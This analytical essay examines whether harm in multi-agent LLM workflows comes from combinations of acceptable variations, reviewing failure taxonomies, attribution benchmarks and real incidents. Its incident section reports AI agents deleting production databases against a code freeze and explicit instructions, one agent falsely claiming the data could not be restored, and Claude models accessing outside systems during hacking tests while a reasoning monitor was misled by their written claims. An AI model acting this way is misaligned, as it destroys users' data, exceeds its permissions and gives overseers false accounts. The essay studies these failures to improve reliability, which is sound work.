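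A company without complete records can still use the limit in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*. Suppose judges reject the extraction agent's record in 2% of runs, the policy notes in 3% and the score in 1%. At most 6% of runs can then contain a rejected output, however the rejections overlap. If 10% of runs end in a wrong payment and nothing else in the workflow failed, then at least 4% of all runs ended in a wrong payment even though every output was acceptable.

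The judges must miss very few errors, because harm caused by a missed error looks exactly like harm caused by resonance. If each of three outputs contains a real error in 10% of runs, and the judges miss one error in twenty, about 1.5% of runs would contain an error that nobody noticed. If the company found harm without an apparent error in 1% of runs, missed errors could explain all of it. It would help to have two people judge each output, and to plant some known errors to see how many the judges catch.

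The test also needs many runs. If resonance causes harm in 1% of them, an experiment with 130 runs (26 tasks repeated five times, as on τ-bench) has a 27% chance of producing no such case. With 1,000 runs, the company could expect about ten. Deliberately introducing imperfect but acceptable outputs would reveal dangerous combinations sooner, but the company would still need normal runs to learn how often they occur.

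The hiring simulation in Kim, Garg and colleagues' study comes closest to this design, although its models do not pass work to one another. Each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all 20, but in the simulation about 20% were. This resulted from choices that each firm would consider normal.

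It is still unclear how much of that result counts as harm. All the firms were filling the same job, so good judges would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. To measure the harm, Kim and colleagues would have to separate the suitable applicants whom every firm rejected from the unsuitable ones, which again requires a trustworthy judgement of each case from outside the models.

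## What annotated records of agent runs show

Researchers have labelled thousands of agent runs, mostly to find out why the runs failed. In some studies, a person or a language model reads a trace and picks from a list of failure types. In others, the labeller identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure. Either kind of label could reveal harm from ordinary variability, but only if the labelling scheme includes a way to record it.

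### Whether labellers agree

Two people who labelled traces at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. For example, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had a language model check 304 agent debates twice for premature consensus, in which the agents settle on an answer too early. The two sets of labels matched 81.2% of the time. The model found premature consensus in about 44% of the debates, so random labels with the same frequency would match 51% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.62.

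When a run can have several labels, researchers often measure agreement between two people by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number either chose. If one person picks A, B and C and another picks B, C and D, the result is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Three people who labelled 200 failed debates for Pitre and colleagues scored 0.82 on broad types of failure and 0.73 on detailed ones.

High agreement scores show that labellers use a list of failure types in the same way, but not that the list identifies causes. Two labellers can agree that an agent ignored a message and both wrongly conclude that this made the run fail.

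### Fourteen ways to fail

Many later studies use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Experts defined its 14 failure modes by reading traces and refining the definitions until they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then helped label more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks.

| Group | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
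|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Agents disobey the task's requirements, repeat steps or don't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Agents ignore one another, withhold information or fail to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Agents stop too early, skip a check or approve faulty work |

The frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but those rates come from models such as GPT-4o and are weak evidence about models of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised success on a small set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%. Changing how the agents sent work back for review raised it to 41%, but most of the tasks still failed.

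MAST has no entry for a run in which every step was acceptable. For example, the insurer's intake agent left the damp smell out of its summary. A labeller who knew about the wrong payment would probably label this "information withholding", even though the insurer accepts similar summaries every day, and would therefore record ordinary variability as a failure.

### Plain errors in newer runs

Many of the failures that labellers find have simple causes. *MASLab* (2025) tested a framework called AgentVerse with a small Qwen model. On two of three tests, more than half of the failures were formatting errors, in which the model failed to list the agents it wanted in the required format. A better model, or a program that rejected badly formatted lists and requested new ones, could prevent most of these errors.

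Newer models make more sophisticated mistakes, but many of their mistakes are still simple. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. In failed runs, the agents most often ignored the advice or checked their own work badly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, faulty checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. The label adds little to knowing that a run failed, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has usually checked it badly. Even so, half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs contained a bad check that did no lasting harm.

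None of these studies reran the seven original frameworks with 2026 models, so it is unclear how the shares of the three groups have changed. The results also depend on the list of failure types used. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub into 65 types and found that 63% of the reports were of types that MAST lacks. When the researchers examined 50 of the reports individually, they judged that 39 did not fit MAST, compared with 33 when sorted by type. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 reports, which gives a kappa of only about 0.32.

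*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that act for different people and keep their own private records. Several MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur there, while other failures arise only because the agents have separate owners. *MAADBench* (2026) adds two groups to MAST: individual agents' reasoning errors and errors that spread. Its software labels a failed step as a spread error if an earlier step failed, so every step with this label follows an earlier failure.

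### Several labels for one debate

Pitre and colleagues come closer to the idea of combined causes, because they expect a failed debate to have more than one cause. Teams of three, five or seven agents typically answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The agents used downloadable models no larger than GPT-OSS-120B, which were weaker than the leading models of 2026. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built their list of errors from the 3,211 wrong runs that had more than one round.

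A debate that began with misused evidence, continued with a weak objection and ended in premature consensus would receive a label for each problem. Pitre and colleagues write that failures "can involve several interacting causes" and warn against treating the labels as a single true explanation.

In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents did not recover from an error or accept a correction. In 83.4%, there was a problem with how they reached agreement. Both occurred in 78.6%, close to the 79.1% expected by chance for two labels this common. The overlap is therefore no evidence that the problems are entangled, although Pitre and colleagues interpret it that way.

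After premature consensus, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.8 times as often as at the same stage of debates without premature consensus. Early agreement could make agents less attentive, or hard questions could produce both problems. Pitre and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

Their main conclusion is that failed correction matters more than the initial mistake. A resilience engineer would say that the debate did not damp the error. However, most of these failures began with a plain error. On the six tests that did not involve coding, 44.2% of debates ended with a wrong answer. In about nine in ten of those failures (40.6% of all debates), most agents had also been wrong from the start. Letting agents look up documents, an ordinary remedy, cut the failure rate on two of the tests from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant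 difference.

### Finding the agent responsible

A team that wants to repair a workflow may simply want to know which agent to change, rather than get a list of labels. Researchers who study failure attribution try to identify the agent and the step responsible.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

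Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. Each had to name one agent and one step per run and marked 15–30% of their choices as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, also required unanimous agreement on one agent and one step.

Language models performed poorly on the task. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random choice. The best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time, barely above the 12% expected by chance.

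*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported better results on the same runs. Its method first looks for suspicious steps and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. A language model then goes through the steps in order and estimates how much closer correcting each one would bring the final answer to the right one. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the labelled step.

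| Method | Automatically designed teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time with the right answer supplied | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six newer models, reading one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Average of the same six models with DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

Better tools help. On the automatically designed teams, almost all of the improvement came from the method rather than from newer models. The hand-built teams are harder partly because their traces average 52 steps, compared with nine for the automatically designed teams.

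### What a single decisive error assumes

This definition leaves out failures like those in the expense workflow, where four of the 27 combinations of shifts lead to a wrong payment on the restaurant claim.

| Extraction | Policy | Scoring | Final score | Agent that takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0 | 48 | Extraction |
| −4 | 0 | −4 | 48 | Extraction |
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 48 | Policy |
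| −4 | −4 | −4 | 44 | Nobody, or extraction |

In the first three cases, correcting either low shift would bring the score to 52, and a person would review the claim. Both shifts are therefore decisive, and the failure is attributed to the earlier agent. In the last case, correcting one shift still leaves the score at 48, so no step is decisive. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that the later steps would change "to ensure correctness", and under that assumption the failure is again attributed to the extraction agent.

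No failure is attributed to the scoring agent, although all three agents vary in exactly the same way. If the company followed these labels and made the extraction agent perfect, the chance of a wrong payment would fall from 14.8% to 11.1%. Making either of the other agents perfect would have the same effect.

Strictly, the definition does not apply, because none of the agents made a mistake by the company's standards. To apply it, a labeller would have to call an acceptable shift an error. The failure-based explanation is therefore part of the definition, so labels that follow the definition cannot be evidence for that explanation.

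Wang and colleagues allow for errors that act together. If no single correction would fix the run, they choose the error whose correction would help most. In one of their examples, agents had to find a character missing from a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, a second passed them on without checking, and a third invented a solution. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped but not fixed the run, so they label the invented solution the decisive error.

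That is a sensible choice, since inventing a solution is a malfunction by any standard. However, the choice can depend on the order of the corrections. With three low shifts in the expense workflow, correcting the extraction agent first leaves the score at 48, and then correcting the policy agent raises it to 52. By this calculation the policy agent would be at fault, whereas under the earlier definition either the extraction agent or no agent is.

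Naming one step can still help in practice, since a team has to begin its repairs somewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to look for the first failure that the trace can support, but acknowledges that one trace may support several explanations. For instance, one agent may plan badly, another may act reasonably on that plan, and a third may reveal the problem during a check.

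### Weak tools or shared causes

Low accuracy could mean that language models are bad at finding the causes of failures, or that many failures have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that the second explanation is more important. Three experts separately reviewed 289 runs and could blame as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%.

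These figures suggest a mixture of clear errors and debatable ones. If every step had been equally debatable, with twice as many single votes as double votes, all three experts would have agreed on only about 5% of the steps. They agreed three times as often, so some errors were probably obvious.

The researchers then had each language model look for the faulty steps three times. They ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them and compared this ranking with one based on the experts' votes. A perfect match would score 1. On hand-built teams, the best model scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random ranking. On automatically designed teams, it scored 0.79, against 0.31 for random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are because they accepted only one answer.

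This is plausible but unproven, because they used newer models and a more forgiving score together. To separate the two effects, they would have to score the same answers both ways. DCFA's results show that a better tool can raise accuracy even when the test accepts only one answer, so weak tools were at least part of the problem.

Disagreement between experts doesn't prove shared causes either. In one example from In and colleagues, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The analysts disagree about what counts as good work, but the failure might still have one cause.

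Researchers could test for shared causes by correcting the disputed steps and rerunning the workflow from there. The cause is shared if correcting either of two steps usually prevents the failure, or if only correcting both does. They would need to repeat each corrected rerun many times and compare the results with uncorrected reruns, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without a correction. Zhang and colleagues relied on experts to judge what a correction would do, and Wang and colleagues relied on a language model.

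### Runs that ended well

Who&When contains only failed runs, and the analysis in *Ask Your Advisor* did not label successful ones. Without labelled successes for comparison, common behaviour can look dangerous. In the expense workflow, for example, the extraction agent shifts low in three of the four combinations that lead to a wrong payment. But it shifts low on a third of all such claims, and a person still reviews the claim in two-thirds of those cases.

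Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong view of the question that persists after correction | 8% | 60% |

The instructions for labelling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. Judging by the labels, agents reason equally badly in both groups, and the debates fail when agents agree too soon or do not accept corrections. But a labeller looking for the reason for a failure may well decide that the agents agreed too early.

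A smaller comparison in the same study avoids this problem. Pitre and colleagues paired 152 debates that reached the right answer with 152 on the same questions that reached a wrong one, and a language model labelled the errors in each without being given the outcomes. It labelled 134 of the 304 debates as having premature consensus, and these were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. So were the debates with two other errors, both kinds of failed recovery.

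The large difference in premature consensus therefore nearly disappeared. The original difference may have come from biased labelling, harder questions in the failed group, or a looser definition, which the researchers tightened for the matched pairs. They did not check the matched pairs for a persistent wrong view of the question, which had shown the largest difference, so that difference may be real.

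Agents that agreed early were about as likely to be right as wrong. This is the best support in these records for Hollnagel's principle that success and failure happen in much the same way. The early agreement is not a case of functional resonance, however, because the labeller counted it as an error and the study does not show that each agent's own answer was acceptable.

Matched runs could also show whether combinations of variations matter. In the expense workflow, a low shift by the extraction agent occurs in 75% of wrong payments and 26% of other outcomes, so it is a weak warning by itself. Two low shifts without a high one occur in every wrong payment and in no other outcome. Researchers could check whether real runs show a similar pattern, with single variations fairly common in both failed and successful runs but certain combinations occurring almost only in failures. Pitre and colleagues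 report the labels for their matched pairs one error at a time, so their results can't be used to test for this pattern.

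## Incidents in deployed systems

Real incidents are persuasive evidence that a type of failure matters outside the laboratory, because nobody stages them to suit a research question. But they are hard to interpret, since reports seldom describe the many occasions when the same people and programs did the same things without harm.

Three questions help to sort these incidents. Would the people or checks that received each contribution have accepted it without knowing the outcome? Did the harm require the contributions to combine, so that removing one would have prevented it? Had the same practices usually worked before?

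When two low shifts cause a wrong payment in the expense workflow, the answer to all three questions is yes. A real case with three yes answers fits functional resonance. A case fits a broken part or control if someone would have rejected one of the contributions when it happened, or if a safeguard did not work as intended. Some published records contain too little information to decide.

The question about acceptance does most of the work, because a necessary combination fits a fault tree just as well.

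### A race between two automated processes

The most detailed record comes from an outage with no reported LLM involvement. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. In October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many of them for over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the way programs find DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

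A program looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can respond. These machines change often, so AWS automated the updates. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines to list. Three other components, called Enactors, apply the plans, and they work independently so that updates continue if one breaks. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it applied.

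On 19 October one Enactor met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers.

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then meets delays | – | 99 |
| Keeps retrying | Applies plan 140 | 140 |
| Applies plan 100, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting old plans | 100 |
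| – | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

The last deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours.

AWS blames a "latent defect", a race condition, meaning a flaw that does harm only when events happen in an unlucky order. That description is accurate, because the Enactor checked the plan's age when it started work but not when it wrote the address. An engineer reviewing the design could have noticed this. AWS turned the automation off worldwide and promised to fix the flaw before turning it back on.

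The same event can also be described as resonance. The Planner, the fast Enactor and the deletion of old plans all worked normally, and the slow Enactor retried as its designers intended. The address record became empty only because the delay coincided with a deletion. AWS writes that the process usually finishes quickly and keeps the records up to date. Because the defect existed every day, the timing is needed to explain why the outage happened that night, but timing alone doesn't explain why the system had no protection against it.

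The case is best classified as partly resonance and partly a faulty control. AWS calls the delays "unusually high", so one contribution may have been outside the normal range. Applying the late plan also broke the system's rule that an older plan must not replace a newer one, and the Enactor would have rejected the plan if it had repeated the check.

Such coincidences happen more often in systems that run faster. Suppose one update in 10,000 is delayed long enough to cause trouble, and an old plan's deletion coincides with the late write in one of every 100 such cases. The outage then happens about once in a million updates. A system that updates a directory every minute would have an outage about every two years, while a clerk who updated it once a day would almost certainly never see one.

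Analysts using FRAM or STPA would ask what happens if a plan takes effect too late, which is the relevant question here. But AWS doesn't mention using either method, so there is no evidence that an analyst would have anticipated this sequence.

### After the address came back

Most of the outage happened after engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses. AWS tracks its physical servers through leases that it must renew regularly, and the renewals had failed while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. This took so long that leases expired before the work finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

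New servers then waited for their network settings, and an automatic health check tested some of them before the settings arrived. The check sometimes failed healthy servers and removed them from service, then restored them after the next successful test. This extra work slowed the health checks, which led other automation to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning that automation off.

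Retrying a failed renewal and removing an unresponsive machine are normally sensible, but in these stages they amplified a breakdown that had already happened, so they fit a cascade better than resonance. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test the recovery procedure. Companies could use the same measures for agents that retry failed tasks or reject one another's work.

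### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

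The deletion mattered because the test and live versions of the application shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which nearly stopped him from trying. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the right internal documents. Replit promised to give the test and live versions separate databases and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

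The harm came from a combination of conditions, since the same deletion in a separate test database would have done little damage. But anyone who had seen the agent ignore the freeze would have objected immediately, so the case fits a component failure better than ordinary variability. A control was also missing. According to SaaStr, Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

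A similar incident in April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the customer's account, by Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS. The company's software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. To fix this, the agent sent the hosting company, Railway, a request to delete a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume contained PocketOS's live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

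Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account, although PocketOS needed it only to manage web addresses. Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made the choice clear. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API, the interface for software, took effect immediately.

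The two accounts disagree on important points. Crane wrote that customers could not limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab describes several levels of access. Before Railway recovered all the data, Crane also wrote that the deletion had destroyed the backups and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Investigators relying on Crane's account would therefore have overestimated the permanent loss but not the disruption, because PocketOS's customers spent a day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

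Several of the conditions were ordinary. Developers often keep tokens on their machines, and scripts had long relied on the API to run commands without confirmation. A narrower token would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive actions without a request. A colleague watching the session would have stopped it, so the case fits a component failure, though the other conditions made the damage much worse.

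The immediate deletion had not always worked well either. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread, a customer asks for any copy of a lost volume from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applies only to the website and that the API deletes permanently. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same window for the API on 1 May. An analyst comparing the website and the API could have found the difference in Railway's documentation without any theory of variability.

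Both agents later wrote confessions. Crane treats the one from Cursor's agent as an admission "on the record", and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent admitted to panicking. These confessions are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action. The saved commands, permissions and instructions are better evidence.

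### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025 a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a *Financial Times* report that blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed "user error", saying that someone had given a role the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. GeekWire noted that the newspaper had reported at least two outages caused by AI tools, but Amazon says the second did not happen.

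Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a second-hand account of the newspaper's story, reports that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer supervising it, and that these were broader than intended. The agent could therefore make a destructive change without the usual approval from several people.

Both versions include wrong permissions, so the case is consistent with a broken control. Amazon is right that a person could have misused the same permissions. But Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of developers to use the tool weekly. A permission error that rarely causes problems when a few people work by hand will cause them more often when agents make many more changes.

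The outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 are closer to failures from ordinary variability. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says the incidents were unrelated, none involved code written by AI, and one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool gave based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

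The public information is not enough to tell whether this was resonance. Wikis go out of date, AI tools summarise what they find, and busy engineers act on advice that usually works, so each step may have seemed acceptable to a colleague. But the tool could also have omitted a warning on the page, or the advice could have looked wrong to anyone familiar with the system. Amazon has not published the page, the advice or the change, or said how often engineers had safely followed similar advice.

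Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the event. The outdated page might also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but that engineer might have noticed its date. If the mistake would not have happened without the tool, the tool was part of the cause, even if the page and the engineer were too.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal Amazon briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors. Roytburg reports that Amazon deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the episode as a lesson in the risks of putting AI into everyday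 operations, but outside analysts depend on the same disputed facts.

### When a security test reached real systems

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show why a harmful combination is not enough to establish resonance. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

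Both the misconfiguration and the models' use of the connection were therefore necessary. Neither was ordinary variability, because the connection was a broken control and Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that the models tended to misread or ignore evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

Anthropic also tested whether the behaviour would recur by simulating the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A persistent tendency explains the 80% rate better than a chance combination of small variations does. The newer models' results are harder to interpret because those models did harm only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

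One of the other incidents did depend on variation between runs. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. A report on only the original run could have made the model seem more reliable than it was.

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it had changed its diagnosis after editing and rerunning parts of the records and examining the models' internal activity. It concluded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their words alone. Anthropic has also commissioned an independent investigation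 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic gave the records to a new monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the same written reasoning that the environment was simulated. This error resembles the anchoring of human reviewers in the coding-agent study.

### A sensible repair at a bad moment

The clearest description of resonance involving an agent is of an unnamed, undated event, in a guest article for VentureBeat by Sayali Patil, who has built automation at Cisco and Splunk. An agent that repairs computer systems detects that one service is responding slowly and restarts it, which is reasonable given the information it has. But three other services are at their busiest, a database is rebuilding an index, and 87% of a shared pool of connections is already in use. The restart sets off a rush of requests,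 and the problem spreads to other services.

The same restart by the agent could be harmless or cause failures, depending on when it happens. As a hypothetical example, suppose the pool has 1,000 connections and the restart briefly requires another 250. On a quiet day, with 600 in use, the total rises to 850 and no requests fail. With 870 in use, the total would have to rise to 1,120, so some requests fail. Their senders try again, which adds to the load.

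In Patil's description, each contribution seems acceptable, the failure seems to require their combination, and restarts usually work. However, the article includes no logs or measurements and doesn't name the company. Patil presents the event as a type of failure she has seen, so it may combine several incidents. She also doesn't say whether the agent used an LLM. The mechanism is plausible, but there isn't enough information to decide the case.

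Patil uses the case to argue for a "resilience budget", a running estimate of how much extra strain a system can take. An agent would have to check the budget before acting, and would wait or ask a person if too little remained. This would damp the variation at the point where it does harm, without making any single service more reliable. It would also help when several agents share a system, because two repairs that are safe separately may together strain it too much.

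In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, predicts worse incidents than those seen so far. Hochstein expects companies to let agents respond first when systems fail. The agents would solve many problems, but one day they would make a difficult one worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since. This is a forecast, so it does not add to the number of known cases.

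### Few cases with several LLM agents

The table applies the three questions to each case.

| Case | Contributions acceptable at the time? | Combination necessary? | Practices usually worked? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly resonance, partly a faulty control |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Yes | Unknown | Broken part and missing control |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | Yes | For scripts, mostly | Broken part, made worse by weak controls |
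| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | No | Probably | Unknown | Broken control |
| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown | Broken control and misaligned behaviour |
| Patil's restart, undated | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently | Undecidable |

None of the cases is known to involve several LLM agents passing work to one another. The Replit and PocketOS incidents each involved one agent, as far as the published accounts show. Anthropic states that every run used a single instance of Claude. The AWS outage, the best match for resonance, involved several automated processes but no reported LLMs.

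TECH+'s *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in a security exercise at OpenAI exchanged information and divided up the work, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. These agents did interact, but they got past a separation that the designers intended, which points to a broken control.

This small sample cannot show that ordinary variability rarely causes harm. A company notices a deleted database within hours and knows what it has lost, but it may never discover a wrong payment like the insurer's. The record therefore probably over-represents sudden failures with an obvious cause, although ordinary variability could still account for only a small share of failures.

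### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the press. According to Patil, reported incidents rose by 21% from 2024 to 2025. This does not show whether agents became more dangerous, because the number of systems in use also changed. If use had doubled, a 21% rise would mean about 40% fewer reported incidents for the same amount of use. Growing media interest could also increase the number of reported incidents, even if incidents did not become more frequent.

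The OECD monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to an agent misinterpreting a routine task. The summary does not mention the token's broad access or the difference between Railway's website and its API. A researcher who counted causes from such summaries would record one agent error and miss the conditions that turned it into a crisis.

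The AI Incident Database does better in one respect, because its *Railway API* page lists the interface as a system implicated in the incident, so someone searching for Railway would find the case. But the database also holds a copy of Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the deletion to Friday 25 April. That day was a Saturday, and the database's own entry correctly gives 24 April. The error is trivial, but researchers reconstructing how events interacted need reliable times, often to the second.

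Useful entries would need different fields. For each contribution, an investigator could record who received it, whether that person or program accepted it, and how often similar contributions had gone through safely. Companies may be unwilling to publish this information, and for many incidents nobody has collected it. Marking these fields "unknown" would still be better than naming a single cause with false confidence.

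### Reports that name one cause

Companies investigate their own incidents and tend to emphasise causes that they can fix or that belong to someone else. Amazon, which sells Kiro, attributes the Cost Explorer disruption to user error. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab admits several weaknesses in Railway's service but gives considerable weight to the agent's poor judgement, and recommends Railway's own tools for agents. Each company's interests affect which contributing factor it calls the cause, though this doesn't make its account false.

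The repairs made after an incident are often more informative than the named cause. Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer disruption on a misconfigured role but also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing review mattered too. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added delays to API deletions and backup deletions and decided to rethink how customers choose tokens. Repairs are imperfect evidence, since companies also fix things that did not contribute to the incident.

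Larger incidents get more detailed reports. AWS publishes summaries of major disruptions, including the October 2025 outage, but lists none for Cost Explorer. A small disruption may not justify such a report, but if ordinary variability usually causes small losses, this practice leaves out the cases researchers most need.

Accounts of an incident can also show only one part of the combination that caused it. Patil writes that engineers may log an incident as a service restart or an overloaded connection pool because their forms have no category for an agent that started the sequence. Headlines about PocketOS, by contrast, named the agent but included little about the token.

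Incidents that cross company boundaries are harder still to control and investigate. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation can control. The evidence can also be split between organisations. Crane had the agent's explanation and the project's rules, while Railway had the details of the token and the backups, and neither account was enough on its own to understand the incident.

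Investigators can miss incidents even when the records are complete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that later turned out to have had internet access. It then widened its search to about 481 million, including the logs of subagents, and found no other cases as serious as the four. But Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, which would not have identified agents that stayed within their permissions and combined acceptable work into a bad result. The scan therefore provides little evidence of how common those cases are.

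### Seeing resonance everywhere afterwards

A calculation supports the complaint that investigators can make resonance fit any accident. Suppose a workflow has 20 steps, and each is slightly unusual in one run out of five, independently of the others. Then 79% of runs contain at least three slightly unusual steps. An investigator who examined only a failed run would probably find three such steps and could connect them in a convincing explanation of the failure, but about four out of five successful runs would also contain at least three.

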